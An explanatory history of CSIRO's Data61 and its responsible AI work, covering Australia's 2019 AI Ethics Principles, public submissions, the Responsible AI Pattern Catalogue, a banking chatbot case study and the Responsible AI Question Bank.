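# CSIRO's Data61 and its responsible AI engineering research

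## 2015 to 2019: the founding of Data61 and the drafting of Australia's AI Ethics Principles

Data61 was the data and digital research unit of the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), Australia's national science agency. CSIRO formed it in 2015 and 2016 by combining one of its own divisions with an outside research centre, National ICT Australia (NICTA). In 2026, CSIRO merged Data61 into a unit called CSIRO Technology. Data61's researchers worked on robotics, machine learning and other digital technology. Some worked on responsible AI, which means developing and using AI systems in ways that benefit people and society and limit harm.

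In 2018 and 2019, a team of foresight researchers at Data61, who advise governments and companies on plausible futures, wrote the discussion paper behind the federal government's AI Ethics Principles. From 2020, a group of Data61 software engineers under Liming Zhu and Qinghua Lu tried to turn such principles into something developers could use.

### A merger under budget pressure

NICTA had done computing research since 2002. In May 2014 the federal government announced that it would stop funding the centre after June 2016, according to the CSIRO Staff Association's *CSIRO pulls the plug on Data61 with Manufacturing amalgamation* (2026). CSIRO was also short of money, because the 2014 budget had cut its funding by A$115 million over four years, according to iTnews' *NICTA no more as CSIRO takes over*. The two organisations negotiated, and on 28 August 2015 two ministers announced Data61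 in a statement published by CSIRO (2015). Its first head was Adrian Turner, an Australian technology entrepreneur who had spent 18 years in Silicon Valley.

The ministers spoke of a research "powerhouse", but the union pointed out that the announcement came with no new federal money. NICTA and CSIRO's Digital Productivity division, the two halves of the merger, each had about 350 staff. iTnews reported that CSIRO had earlier signalled that as many as 200 NICTA staff could lose their jobs. NICTA remained a separate legal entity until at least July 2016, which is probably why government sources give different founding dates. CSIROpedia's *Computational Informatics and Digital Productivity* (2016) gives 2015, and PEAN's *Data61* gives 2016.

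Data61 had sites at Eveleigh and Marsfield in Sydney, and staff at Pullenvale and Dutton Park in Queensland, Clayton in Victoria and Black Mountain in Canberra.

Zhu and Lu both came from NICTA. Zhu worked there from 2006, became a research director at Data61 in 2015 and headed the unit in 2025 and 2026, according to CSIRO's *Dr Liming Zhu*. Lu began a PhD at NICTA and the University of New South Wales in 2009 and later designed blockchain-based software. Lu now leads CSIRO's Software Systems Research Group and, according to CSIRO's *Dr Qinghua Lu*, is the only member from Australia on the United Nations' 40-person scientific panel on AI. In a 2022 CSIRO interview, *AI you can trust, thanks to new reusable guidelines*, Lu said this work on responsible AI began in 2020. The government had already published its principles by then.

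### The April 2019 discussion paper

In 2018 the federal government announced funding for a national AI ethics framework, and the industry department (then called Industry, Innovation and Science) paid Data61 to draft one. Data61 delivered the draft as a discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence: Australia's Ethics Framework* (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019). The department released it on 5 April 2019 and took written comments until 31 May.

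Neither Zhu nor Lu is among the paper's eight authors. The corresponding author was Stefan Hajkowicz, a strategic foresight specialist with a doctorate in geography. Creative Innovation Global's *Dr Stefan Hajkowicz*, a conference biography from that April, lists him as leader of both the Data61 Insight Team and the ethics framework project. Emma Schleiger, one of the two first authors, has a doctorate in clinical neuroscience. So the draft came from Data61's policy consulting side, although its reviewers included the AI researcher Toby Walsh, the law professor Lyria Bennett Moses and the philosopher Julian Savulescu.

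The team consulted 91 invited people at workshops in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Perth. It counted 62% of them as coming from industry, 22% from universities and 16% from government. The count had no category for consumer or community groups, though experts from community organisations sat on the steering committee. Participants talked first about Australia's opportunities in AI, then about reducing the risks of AI, and some warned that too much regulation would deny the country a leading role.

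Dawson and colleagues built their argument on cases and listed the principles at stake in each. In 2016 researchers showed that they could identify individuals in a supposedly de-identified health dataset on a government website by combining it with other public information. In Houston, a school district used a proprietary system to grade teachers and in some cases fire them. The teachers' union sued because nobody could inspect how the system worked, and the district settled and stopped using it. Investigators also found that the errors of COMPAS, a tool that predicts for American judges who will reoffend, fell unfairly on Black Americans. Dawson and colleagues left out military AI and also "general" AI comparable to human intelligence, which they did not think likely by 2030.

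*Artificial Intelligence: Australia's Ethics Framework* proposed eight principles. An AI system must generate benefits greater than its costs, do no harm, comply with the law, protect privacy and not discriminate unfairly. The other principles were transparency and explainability, contestability (an efficient way to challenge an algorithm's use or output) and accountability. The paper stated that goals alone were not enough and added a toolkit of nine measures: impact assessments, internal or external review, risk assessments, best practice guidelines, industry standards, collaboration between business and academia, monitoring, avenues of appeal, and public consultation.

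The toolkit covers most measures in a page or less. The exception is a sample risk assessment, which shows how far the toolkit still was from a usable method. The user rates a risk's likelihood, from rare to almost certain, and its consequence, from insignificant to critical. A grid combines the two ratings into a grade of low, moderate, high or extreme. Each grade has a list of actions except extreme, which is marked only "Unacceptable risk". The actions range from testing and internal monitoring for low risks to external review, legal advice and a detailed appeals plan for high ones.

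A further table is supposed to help the user choose the ratings, but it rates the factors that affect likelihood on the scale for consequences, so those ratings can't be carried over to the grid. The table also never uses the rating "moderate", although the grid has a column for it. And it rates any system that uses a major database of sensitive data, such as health records, as critical for privacy. In the grid, a critical consequence is extreme unless its likelihood is rare, so the scheme, read literally, would make a good deal of medical AI unacceptable. The authors did call the scheme just one example and asked for comments. Hajkowicz and Schleiger also conceded, in CSIRO's *Artificial intelligence in Australia needs to get ethical*, that principles "can only go so far" and that someone would have to work out how to implement them.

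### What the department changed

On 7 November 2019 the department published its own list of eight principles, which replaced three of the draft's eight with new ones. The full text is in *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), which now appears under the department's current name, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

| Draft, April 2019 | Final, November 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|
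| Generates net-benefits | Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | No more weighing of benefits against costs; society and the environment come in |
| Do no harm | No direct successor; Reliability and safety is nearest | The ban on systems designed to harm or deceive gives way to a requirement that systems work as intended |
| Regulatory and legal compliance | None | Dropped |
| None | Human-centred values | New: human rights, diversity and individual autonomy |
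| Fairness | Fairness | Adds inclusion and accessibility; loses the warning about biased training data |
| Privacy protection | Privacy protection and security | "Private data" becomes "privacy rights and data protection"; adds security |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Notice of any algorithm that affects a person narrows to significant effects; people should be able to find out when they are dealing with an AI system |
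| Contestability | Contestability | "Efficient" becomes "timely"; the effect must be significant, but may fall on a group or the environment |
| Accountability | Accountability | Covers each phase of a system's life; adds human oversight |

The tone also softened. Seven of the eight draft principles used "must", while the headline statements of the final eight all use "should". In the draft's summary, the accountability principle held people accountable for an algorithm's effects "even if the impacts are unintended", but the version in the draft's final chapter had already dropped those words, and the November text does not include them.

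The department explained the rewrite in general terms, saying it had analysed the submissions and consulted experts from business, academia and community groups. It did not link any change to a particular submission, so the reasons have to be inferred by comparing texts. In one close match, the explanation under "human-centred values" calls for AI that will "augment, complement and empower human cognitive, social and cultural skills", a phrase taken directly from the European Commission's expert guidelines of April 2019. The digital rights group Access Now (2019) had quoted that passage to the department in May as a model to follow, but the guidelines were public and officials may have found it themselves.

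### The objections, and whether the final text met them

The department received about 130 submissions, many of them favourable. The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) called the paper "an excellent piece of work". The most useful of the favourable submissions came from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation that works on the technical side of ethical AI. In *Gradient Institute’s submission to the public consultation*, Caetano and Simpson-Young (2019) welcomed the project but pointed out that an AI system could satisfy all eight principles and spread great benefits fairly while giving people no choice about whether or how to deal with it. They asked for autonomy to be added to the list, and it was added in November.

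They also asked the government to keep principles, which state what a society values, separate from the laws, institutions and engineering that put them into practice. The final list is closer to this than the draft was, because it no longer includes legal compliance. They wrote that a computer cannot follow the instruction "be fair", so someone has to state the aim mathematically, for instance as maximising profit on condition that the margins on men and women differ by no more than 10%. They wanted AI systems to be treated as engineering artefacts, with a new engineering discipline for data-driven software. The November text does not include this proposal, which is close to the programme that Zhu and Lu's group began a year later.

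The privacy specialists were much less happy. Anna Johnston of the consultancy Salinger Privacy (2019) and two colleagues told the department that the paper got Australian privacy law wrong. The Privacy Act covers "personal information", which is much broader than the draft's "private data". The paper also omitted state and territory privacy laws, which bind many of the organisations likely to build AI. Above all, it treated consent as the foundation of privacy law, when consent is one of several exceptions to the limits on collecting, using and disclosing information. That mistake matters for AI in particular because training data has often been collected for another purpose. A hospital collects records to treat patients, and training a model on them is a secondary use, which the law forbids unless an exception applies. Asking everyone in a large dataset for consent is seldom practical,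 so developers will usually need a research exemption and the ethical review it requires, neither of which the paper discussed.

The department removed the errors by removing the discussion of the law. The new principles don't mention "private data" or consent, or explain when an organisation may use personal information to train a model. In an update that November, Johnston called them "motherhood statements" and complained that their only suggestion for maintaining privacy was anonymisation. That is a little harsh, because they also call for proper data governance and security. But anonymisation is their only worked example, which is strange because the first case in the earlier paper was a failure of anonymisation. Johnston added that the department had contacted none of the submission's authors.

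Access Now objected to starting with net benefits. It argued that this allows a large gain for many to outweigh a serious wrong to a few, whereas human rights law starts from harms that no benefit can justify. It also asked who would calculate the net benefit, and whether savings for taxpayers would count against losses to people on welfare. The argument against starting with net benefits relies heavily on the order of the list. Dawson and colleagues had written that all the principles should be considered, and a beneficial system that discriminated would still have failed on fairness. But Access Now's question about calculation was a good one, because the paper did not explain how anyone would work out a net benefit.

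Access Now largely got its way on this point. The department dropped the net-benefit test and made respect for human rights part of a principle. The new text does allow interference with certain rights where it is "reasonable, necessary and proportionate", but human rights law has a similar test, and Access Now accepted that rights sometimes conflict. Its other main complaint was that "do no harm" was too weak, because the principle only forbade systems *designed* to harm people and most of the damage from AI is unintended. The department deleted the principle instead of strengthening it. The new text still says, under reliability and safety, that systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risks" and, under wellbeing, that organisations should account for negative impacts. Access Now had also specifically praised the words about unintended impacts in the accountability principle, and the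 department deleted those too.

Roger Clarke's *Submission re AI Report* (2019) was the most hostile of the three. Clarke, a consultant and visiting professor with a long record in privacy advocacy, had distilled about 30 earlier sets of AI principles into a list of 50. The draft covered 12 of them (24%), while the European guidelines covered 74%. The percentages deserve some caution because Clarke wrote the list, did the scoring himself and gave every item the same weight. The gap is still large, and the final text fills some of it by adding reliability, security and human oversight.

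Clarke's deeper objection was to relying on ethics at all. Clarke argued that the threats were serious enough that anyone deploying AI should have to show it was safe, and that self-regulation by companies and agencies could not achieve that. Clarke proposed co-regulation rather than detailed statutes, because nobody yet understood the problems well enough to write them. The charge that the paper assumed self-regulation might suffice is not quite fair, since Dawson and colleagues had written that an ethical framework "on its own will not ensure" safe AI and had placed theirs among other tools that included laws. But they proposed no law, and other submissions raised this gap. ACCAN, the telecommunications consumer body, asked for compliance and enforcement procedures in *AI Ethics Framework*, and the consumer researchers at CPRC called for stronger consumer protection laws alongside the framework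 in *Submission to Department of Industry, Innovation and Science*.

The principles released in November are voluntary, with no regulator and no penalty. According to the blog post *If society seeks or needs responsible development and use of AI technologies*, the government acknowledged in its accompanying text that the framework "may need to be supplemented". The post argued that the consultation should have asked whether this was a matter for ethics or for law before it asked which principles were right. National Australia Bank, Commonwealth Bank, Telstra, Microsoft and Flamingo AI volunteered to test the principles in practice, as Digital Watch's *Australia releases AI ethics principles* reported.

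### What people wanted from contestability

In *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), Lyons, Velloso and Miller of the University of Melbourne studied one of the principles, contestability. They used the submissions to find out what people expect when they ask for a way to challenge an algorithm's decision. As far as they knew, Australia's AI ethics framework was the first to make contestability a separate principle.

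Henrietta Lyons read all 116 submissions whose writers had agreed to publication, then searched them for terms such as "appeal", "redress" and "compensation". At least one such term appeared in 65 submissions. Lyons coded the passages around these terms and grouped the codes into themes, without deciding on the themes beforehand.

The submitters disagreed about what contestability is. Some saw it as a democratic right, others as part of accountability or fairness, or as a practical way to protect people's autonomy. But they largely agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals against organisations that know far more than they do about how a decision was made. Many therefore wanted it to be enforceable, and the Law Council of Australia wrote that there could be no proper contestability otherwise. An AI forum at the accounting firm KPMG, however, worried that a right to complain puts all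 the work on the victims.

Most submitters who proposed a way to challenge AI decisions suggested the channels that already exist for human decisions, which are an internal review, then an ombudsman, a regulator, a tribunal or a court. National Australia Bank wanted the same accountability rules for human and machine decisions, and warned that a person who remakes a contested decision may introduce bias. Only a few submitters, including the AI Now Institute in New York, considered building a way to challenge decisions into the AI system itself. No submission described in detail how a person would lodge a request.

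Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that the submissions are not a sample of the public. Only four of the 65 came from community organisations, and the people most exposed to automated decisions are mostly absent. The study is better evidence of what informed organisations had and had not considered by 2019 than of public opinion.

The final principle only partly addresses those findings. Microsoft had said that "the algorithm" was too narrow a target, and the principle now uses the term "AI system". Several submitters had asked about harm to groups, and the principle now includes them. It also calls for enough access to the system's information and inferences to make a challenge effective. But many had asked what counts as a "significant" impact, and the department says that it depends on the context. The principle does not specify who should conduct a review, and no rule requires a company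 to offer one.

### The principles today

Official accounts differ on whose work the principles are. The Department of Finance's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), which the federal, state and territory governments share, credits Data61 and the industry department together. APS Academy's *AI Ethics principles*, a training page for federal public servants, says the department led the work. Schleiger's profile on The Conversation, *Emma Schleiger*, says only that the discussion paper "informed" the principles. The comparison of the two lists supports the profile's account, because five headings survived in some form but the department replaced or rewrote most of the text under them.

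In October 2025 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the Guidance for AI Adoption, which it describes as an evolution of the principles and of a later safety standard. On 2 December 2025 it updated the principles' page, where it now refers to them in the past tense, writing that they "guided" businesses and governments and "were part of" the government's commitment to responsible AI. It has not formally withdrawn them on that page, which still has the full text. In 2026 other federal bodies still treated the principles as current. The APS Academy presented them that way to public servants, and Australian Government Architecture, the federal catalogue of digital policies and standards, listed all eight with a link to the department's page.

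## 2020 to 2024: the pattern catalogue that turned principles into engineering practice

In May 2021, the year after Lu's work on responsible AI began, CSIRO reorganised Data61 around artificial intelligence. That month's federal budget had included A$124 million for AI. According to InnovationAus, the new strategy put up to 70 jobs at risk and created about 100 others, 30 of them for postdoctoral researchers. CSIRO also stopped supporting Trustworthy Systems, one of Data61's best-known groups.

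### The end of the seL4 group

Trustworthy Systems had built seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can access. In 2009 the group, then part of NICTA, completed a computer-checked mathematical proof that seL4's code does what its specification requires, the first such proof for an operating system kernel. Defence and aerospace projects have since used seL4.

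In iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*, a CSIRO spokesperson said the group's field was a "mature area of technology" that was "now well supported outside the organisation", and that CSIRO would put more into emerging areas such as trustworthy AI. In June, CSIRO chief executive Larry Marshall told a Senate hearing that AI was the priority and that it was hard to build an Australian industry on seL4 because it was open source. He said Data61 would be "a little more focused and narrower", Sadler reported in *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped*.

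Gernot Heiser, the group's founder and a professor at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), answered on the blog microkerneldude. In *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (2021), whose title mocks CSIRO's position, Heiser listed problems that were still unsolved. The kernel could not yet stop programs from leaking secrets through the timing of their operations, and the proofs did not cover multicore processors. Heiser added that AI needs secure software underneath it, because nobody should trust their life to an AI system if a hacker can change its decisions. A later post, *Dishonest and Contradictory* (2021), compared what CSIRO had told different audiences. Management had told the unions that it was leaving areas that lacked scale, scientific novelty "and/or" market demand, but had told the press that industry supported seL4 well. CSIRO also kept its blockchain research, although that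 was not AI either.

Heiser was defending his own group, and the "and/or" partly protected CSIRO from the charge of contradiction. But the list of open problems is specific, and calling the field mature doesn't answer it. Marshall's other reason, that CSIRO preferred to spend the money on AI, is a more plausible explanation for the decision. UNSW paid for the team until the end of the year, and in July Trustworthy Systems announced its return to the university.

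Lu and Zhu's group started by asking developers what they did about principles such as contestability and human wellbeing. Nobody has written a precise specification for these principles, so the group could not prove that a system met them the way one can prove that a kernel meets its specification.

### What CSIRO's own developers said

From February to April 2021, three interviewers questioned 21 CSIRO scientists and engineers who built or used AI. Ten worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five on land and water. Each received a summary of the eight AI Ethics Principles and picked the three or four that mattered most in their work. The interviewers then asked how each principle came up, what the person had done about it and what tools would have helped. The median interview lasted 37 minutes.

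The group wrote three papers based on these conversations. *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) identified the engineering problems and suggested a first list of solutions. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022), which first appeared as "Towards Operationalising Responsible AI", covered the stages of development in more detail. Schleiger and Hajkowicz, who had worked on the 2019 discussion paper, co-wrote the third, *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021).

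The interviews revealed four main gaps:

- Teams assessed ethical risk once and then forgot about it, although some AI systems keep learning after release. One interviewee described a lengthy privacy assessment, but it was not designed for AI.
- Teams left ethical requirements out or stated them as aims that nobody could check. One person working on forecasts of grass yields said the environmental benefit made you "feel good", which is not something a tester can verify.
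- Developers thought about ethics mostly in connection with data and models and much less in the design of the whole system.
- Interviewees wanted to monitor systems after release but had little guidance on how to do it.

The tools were poor too. One team had to go through its footage by hand to make sure that no frame contained a person.

Some interviewees raised problems that better tools would not solve. One thought explanations were needed only until people know that a system works. Another had chosen a slightly worse-performing model because its predictions were easier to explain. A third, who worked with drones, asked who is responsible when the remote pilot tries to disable the system but the communications link has failed.

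Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that people from a single organisation may not represent AI developers in general. CSIRO is also a research agency, so its staff probably face less pressure to ship products than developers at a bank or a start-up. The study is good evidence that these gaps exist, but it can't show how common they are elsewhere.

### How the group built the catalogue

In software engineering, a pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring problem in a given context, written in a standard form so that other developers can find and reuse it. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) thought that principles were too vague to build from, while most technical research dealt only with the few principles that mathematics can express, such as privacy and fairness. In March 2022, their paper *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* proposed work on governance, development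 processes and the design of the AI system itself, which became the three parts of the Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue.

To fill the catalogue, the group carried out a multivocal literature review, which covers academic papers and also "grey" literature, meaning material that companies, governments and other practitioners publish outside journals and books. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, describe the steps:

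1. They set one question, which was what solutions for responsible AI they could identify.
2. They combined three search terms, "AI", "responsible" and "solution", with synonyms for each. Many synonyms for "responsible" came from the eight Australian principles.
3. They searched the titles of items in four academic databases and Google Scholar, and used ordinary Google for the grey literature, up to 31 July 2022.
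4. They kept items that presented a solution or a tool, and dropped those that only discussed principles or only dealt with algorithms.
5. On the academic side, they picked highly cited papers on responsible AI and on each principle, and followed citations from there. On the grey side, they stopped after ten pages of Google results.

The researchers ended up with 205 academic items and 69 items of grey literature. The grey literature count understates the material because they counted all 13 of Microsoft's tools as one item. They then turned recurring solutions into patterns. For instance, several papers used federated learning to protect privacy, with each participant training a model on its own data and sharing only the results, so "federated learner" became a pattern.

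This is a sensible way to find out what people have proposed. But under the selection rules, an item could qualify by presenting a solution without evidence that it worked.

An early 2023 version of the catalogue had 63 patterns:

- **Governance, 24 patterns.** Eight are for a whole industry (such as certification), eight for an organisation (such as an ethics committee) and eight for a team (such as recruiting people with different backgrounds).
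- **Process, 17 patterns.** These follow development from requirements to operation. One has the team ask at the start whether the problem needs AI at all.
- **Product, 22 patterns.** These are parts of the AI system or of the infrastructure around it, such as a component that records evidence for later audits.

The current website, CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, adds groups of patterns for interaction between people and AI and for individual principles, but gives no new total number of patterns. It also links the catalogue to the European Union's AI Act and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. CSIRO has replaced much of the ethics vocabulary, so the "ethics committee" is now a "risk committee".

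### One pattern in full

CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher* is a typical entry. Here are its fields, with the wording shortened:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Summary | Users can turn the AI component on or off when they need to |
| Type of pattern | Product |
| Objective | Trustworthiness (the system meets the principles) and trust (people believe that it does) |
| Target users | Software architects and developers |
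| Impacted stakeholders | Operators, users and consumers |
| Relevant principles | Human-centred values; privacy protection and security; contestability |
| Regulations and standards | EU AI Act; ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Context | AI systems should support people's ability to decide for themselves |
| Problem | How can users switch the AI on and off efficiently? |
| Solution | Build in a switch, including a kill switch that stops the AI at once. In critical situations, an expert approves or overrides decisions first. A fallback can undo a decision afterwards, a guard keeps the AI within set conditions, and a separate channel takes complaints |
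| Benefits | More trust; users can override the AI |
| Drawbacks | Performance depends on the system's other components; switching back and forth may disrupt a system that works in real time |
| Related patterns | Sandbox, digital twin (a simulation that predicts risks), suitability assessment, design modelling, human-AI interaction patterns |
| Known uses | Tesla's Autopilot; Waymo cars with safety drivers; Baidu's self-driving minibus |

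The entry is much more useful to an architect than the principle of "human-centred values" because it breaks a vague demand for human control into a switch, an approval step, a way to undo actions and a complaints channel, each of which a team can build and test.

The evidence in the entry is weaker. All three known uses are vehicles, which work in real time, and the entry warns that the pattern may cause trouble in real-time systems. These examples show that companies have built such switches, but not that the switches made anyone safer. The entry's list of drawbacks also omits the drone specialist's point, raised in the interviews, that the switch itself can fail.

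### A chatbot for financial services

*Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's most detailed worked example, a customer service chatbot. One co-author was at the bank Westpac and another at the software company Atlassian. The paper opens with ChatGPT, then three months old, but its own chatbot is an older kind, built on IBM's Watson Assistant. Staff write the answers in advance, and the software learns from sample questions which answer fits a customer's message. This leaves the chatbot little room to make things up, and most of the risks come from the scripts, the sample questions and the connections to other systems.

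Lu and colleagues match risks with patterns at each of six stages but don't include the patterns' drawbacks in that matching. Most of the drawbacks below come from the catalogue and from an earlier collection of product patterns, *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022). Those for testing and deployment follow from how the patterns work.

| Stage | Risks | Some of the patterns | Costs |
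|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Unethical purpose; offensive name or tone | Risk assessment, ethical user story, verifiable requirement | Risk ratings are partly subjective |
| Design | Sensitive or biased sample questions; experts who are all alike | Diverse team, ethics training | Harder communication; training covers only part of the subject |
| Implementation | Wrong settings; weak points in data storage or links between systems | AI mode switcher, registry of matching versions | More complexity |
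| Testing | Ethical problems in the test cases | Review of test cases, ethical acceptance test | Experts' time |
| Deployment | Faults that reach many customers at once | Phased release, standard reports to regulators and customers | Two versions to run side by side |
| Monitoring | Wrong metrics; unethical questions or answers; biased feedback | "Black box" that logs conversations, independent oversight | Less privacy; overseers who may not be independent |

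The group included risk assessment at all six stages to correct the habit, which it had found in the interviews, of assessing risk only once. Repeating the assessment is demanding, and CSIRO's *RAI Risk Assessment*, the catalogue entry for this pattern, warns that assessment can draw attention and resources away from reducing risks.

One requirement shows how the patterns fit together. At the planning stage, an Indigenous customer asks for answers in English and in an Indigenous language, and the team records this as a user story. The team then turns the story into a testable requirement that every response must come with language options, including an Indigenous one. Before release, subject experts test whether the chatbot meets it. This closes one of the gaps from the interviews, because somebody can now fail the chatbot for not being inclusive. However, the requirement doesn't specify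 which of Australia's many Indigenous languages the chatbot should use or how good the translation has to be, so a poor translation into one language would pass.

Other patterns fit the chatbot less closely. The catalogue's AI mode switcher gives users control while the system runs, but in the chatbot it means that developers approve settings suggested by machine learning before release, and the customer gets no switch. The case study also led Lu and colleagues to add two patterns. One of them, k-fold cross-validation, is a standard method for testing a model on data held back from training. It can measure how often the chatbot matches a question to the wrong answer, but it won't reveal whether the scripted answer is unfair.

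### When principles conflict

Developers who follow the catalogue may still have to choose between principles. The interviewees had described several such choices. Combining people's records protects privacy but can make a model less reliable. One team restricted the variation in its data to find a signal more easily, which somewhat reduced fairness. Sanderson and colleagues found that developers often favoured one principle instead of bringing the people affected together to weigh the options.

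Some patterns create conflicts between principles. The chatbot's black box stores what customers said, which helps auditors hold the bank to account but creates a privacy problem. The federated learner protects privacy but can introduce sampling bias, because the participants' data may not represent everyone. Lu and colleagues' table in *Responsible-AI-by-Design* lists this drawback but marks fairness as not applicable to the pattern.

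In 2023 Sanderson, Douglas and Lu compiled ten tensions and other interactions between ethical aims. One is that a more accurate system may be harder to explain. In 2024 Sanderson, Schleiger and three colleagues compared five ways of settling such conflicts and concluded that none would suit every organisation. They proposed that developers look for tensions early, rank and weight the aims, and then justify and document their choice.

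Documentation would be an improvement, because a customer or regulator could challenge a written reason. But someone would still have to set the weights, and who that should be is much the same question Access Now raised in 2019 when it asked who would calculate an AI system's net benefit.

### Evidence and uptake

Lu and colleagues wrote that the chatbot example demonstrated the catalogue's usefulness in identifying and reducing risks. The example does show that the catalogue has relevant patterns for every stage. However, they did not compare the chatbot with one built without the patterns, and they reported no figures for errors, complaints or harm. They were also judging a catalogue they had compiled themselves.

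Lu and colleagues address doubts about effectiveness mostly within the catalogue's entries. Each entry lists drawbacks, and they say it also covers remaining risks and points to ways of measuring the results. This is more candid than most ethics guidance and helps a team decide against a pattern, but it doesn't show how much harm the pattern prevents.

A better defence is that many of the patterns have a track record in other fields. Aviation has long used certification and independent accident investigation, and engineers add spare components so that a machine keeps working when one fails. These methods may not work as well for AI. Accident investigators start from an obvious crash, but a customer who gets worse answers than others may never find out. A spare copy of a model is also little help against bias, because it will make the same mistakes. The catalogue's "multi-model decision-maker",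 which compares different models, is more promising against bias, though it takes more skill and effort to build.

A fair test of the catalogue would not be very hard to design. Researchers could give several teams the same brief but only half of them the catalogue, then ask outside reviewers to look for faults without knowing which teams had it. This would show whether the patterns change what developers build, though it would not measure harm to real customers.

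The chatbot paper mentions only one user of the catalogue, CSIRO, which was applying it to its own AI projects in early 2023. The group was also developing software to automate risk assessment by linking the patterns to a database of AI incidents and a bank of risk questions.

The 2022 roadmap won a distinguished paper award, and the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* published the catalogue paper in April 2024. Lu, Zhu, Whittle and Xu turned the material into a book for practitioners, *Responsible AI: Best Practices for Creating Trustworthy AI Systems* (Addison-Wesley, 2024). In *Australia has a strong hand. Are we playing it well?*, Zhu told business readers that the approach could give companies "a high level of governance confidence and technical soundness", but the published evidence does not support that much confidence.

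The catalogue had not clearly changed everyday practice by the start of 2025, either. That January, researchers in Gothenburg published *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), for which they interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51. They still found a distinct lack of frameworks and resources to guide responsible development. The study is small and did not test Data61's catalogue, so it can't show that the patterns fail. But its participants described much the same gap as the 21 CSIRO staff had four years earlier.

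## 2023 to 2026: risk assessment, foundation models and agents

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many organisations began to build on foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and can do many different tasks. Another company has usually trained the model, so the team building on it can't inspect the training data or repair the model. Lu and Zhu's group had already started a question bank for finding risks, and extended it to cover model suppliers. The group also began to design the software that surrounds a model.

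### The Question Bank

The Responsible AI Question Bank is for finding risks, whereas the 2019 discussion paper gave readers a grid for grading them. In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) reviewed 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk and chose five that already contained questions, from the European Union, the Canadian government, the New South Wales government, Microsoft and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They extracted 382 questions and merged those on similar topics, which left 293. They published an early version as *QB4AIRA* (2023). After trials, they revised the questions and added 10 from the EU's AI Act and 22 from the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. The 2024 version has 245 questions.

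Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles are the top level of the question bank. Each principle has one broad question, with categories, sub-categories and detailed questions at three levels below it. For transparency, the level 1 question, for executives, is whether all users can understand the outcome. The level 2 question, for managers, is whether the team designed the system to be interpretable from the start. The level 3 question, for developers, is whether the team looked for the simplest and most interpretable model possible.

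The question bank covers the principles unevenly, with 57 questions on accountability and four on contestability. It was compiled from existing frameworks, so it has the same gaps as they do. Only the Canadian and New South Wales frameworks included any questions on contestability.

In early 2023 the group tried the questions on eight projects at an Australian national research organisation, in fields such as food, health and energy. An assessor interviewed each team for an hour and a half, asked three to five questions per principle and graded the risks by likelihood and impact. A second round of interviews went into more detail. The questions made the leader of a drug discovery project think for the first time about who owned chemical formulas stored in university repositories. Accountability was rated the riskiest principle, mainly because projects had not documented who was responsible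 for what. Contestability was rated a low risk, but the projects were at an early stage and had few users who could have contested anything.

Some teams found the questions excessive or irrelevant to their stage of work, so the researchers linked each question to a stage of development. The trial is good evidence that the questions can reveal risks a team has missed. It did not compare the question bank with another checklist or an ordinary discussion, so it can't show that the bank finds more risks than either would.

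Lee and colleagues also suggest a way to score a high-risk system against the AI Act. The user answers 21 questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and each "yes" earns one point. A score of 21 means full compliance, and the user decides where partial compliance begins. This is too crude for a legal check, because a system without human oversight loses one point, the same as a system its maker forgot to register. As written, "not applicable" also earns nothing, so a system to which one question doesn't apply can never reach 21.

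### Following a question to its evidence

The researchers acknowledge that yes/no questions can encourage box-ticking, so they ask for evidence and pair questions with measurements. They tried this in a framework for investors, which Lee, Perera and colleagues developed with the fund manager Alphinity and described in *Integrating ESG and AI* (2024). ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, three areas other than profit on which many investors judge companies.

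From April to September 2023, the team interviewed 28 Australian and global companies. Of the companies invited, 34% declined, some because they had done little with AI and others because the subject was commercially sensitive. Of those interviewed, 40% had internal policies on responsible AI. Data privacy was their most common concern, and none raised human rights or modern slavery as a concern. The companies that declined may well have been less prepared, so 40% is probably too high for companies in general.

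An investor uses the framework in three steps:

1. **Look at how the industry uses AI.** The framework lists three uses for each of nine sectors, such as credit scoring in finance. The investor counts how many of nine environmental and social topics a use affects, for better or worse. Eight or more means a high impact and three or fewer a low one.
2. **Check the company's governance.** Ten indicators cover matters such as the board's knowledge of AI.
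3. **Examine its practices in depth.** There are 42 questions with 42 metrics, and the result is a rating of unacceptable, weak, moderate or strong.

Counting topics measures how many areas a use of AI affects but not how serious the effects are. A use that severely damaged human rights but affected nothing else would be rated "low" impact. A separate flag based on the AI Act's risk categories should catch some of these cases.

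In the third step, the investor works from a principle to a metric. For accountability, the investor first asks whether the company has made someone responsible for AI. The investor then looks at indicators such as incident management, asking whether the company has a clear process for telling outsiders about serious AI incidents. The metric is the number of incidents the company has reported to them.

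That number is hard for an investor to interpret without also knowing how many serious incidents the company recorded internally. A company that reports no incidents may have had none or may have hidden them, and one that reports ten may just be more honest. Lee and colleagues added instructions to the investors' version on how to judge the quality of answers, but had not yet done so for the whole bank.

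CSIRO and Alphinity released the framework in April 2024. More than 1,000 people downloaded the report in the first week, and about 100 downloaded the toolkit. The downloads indicate interest but do not measure whether an assessment changed any investment.

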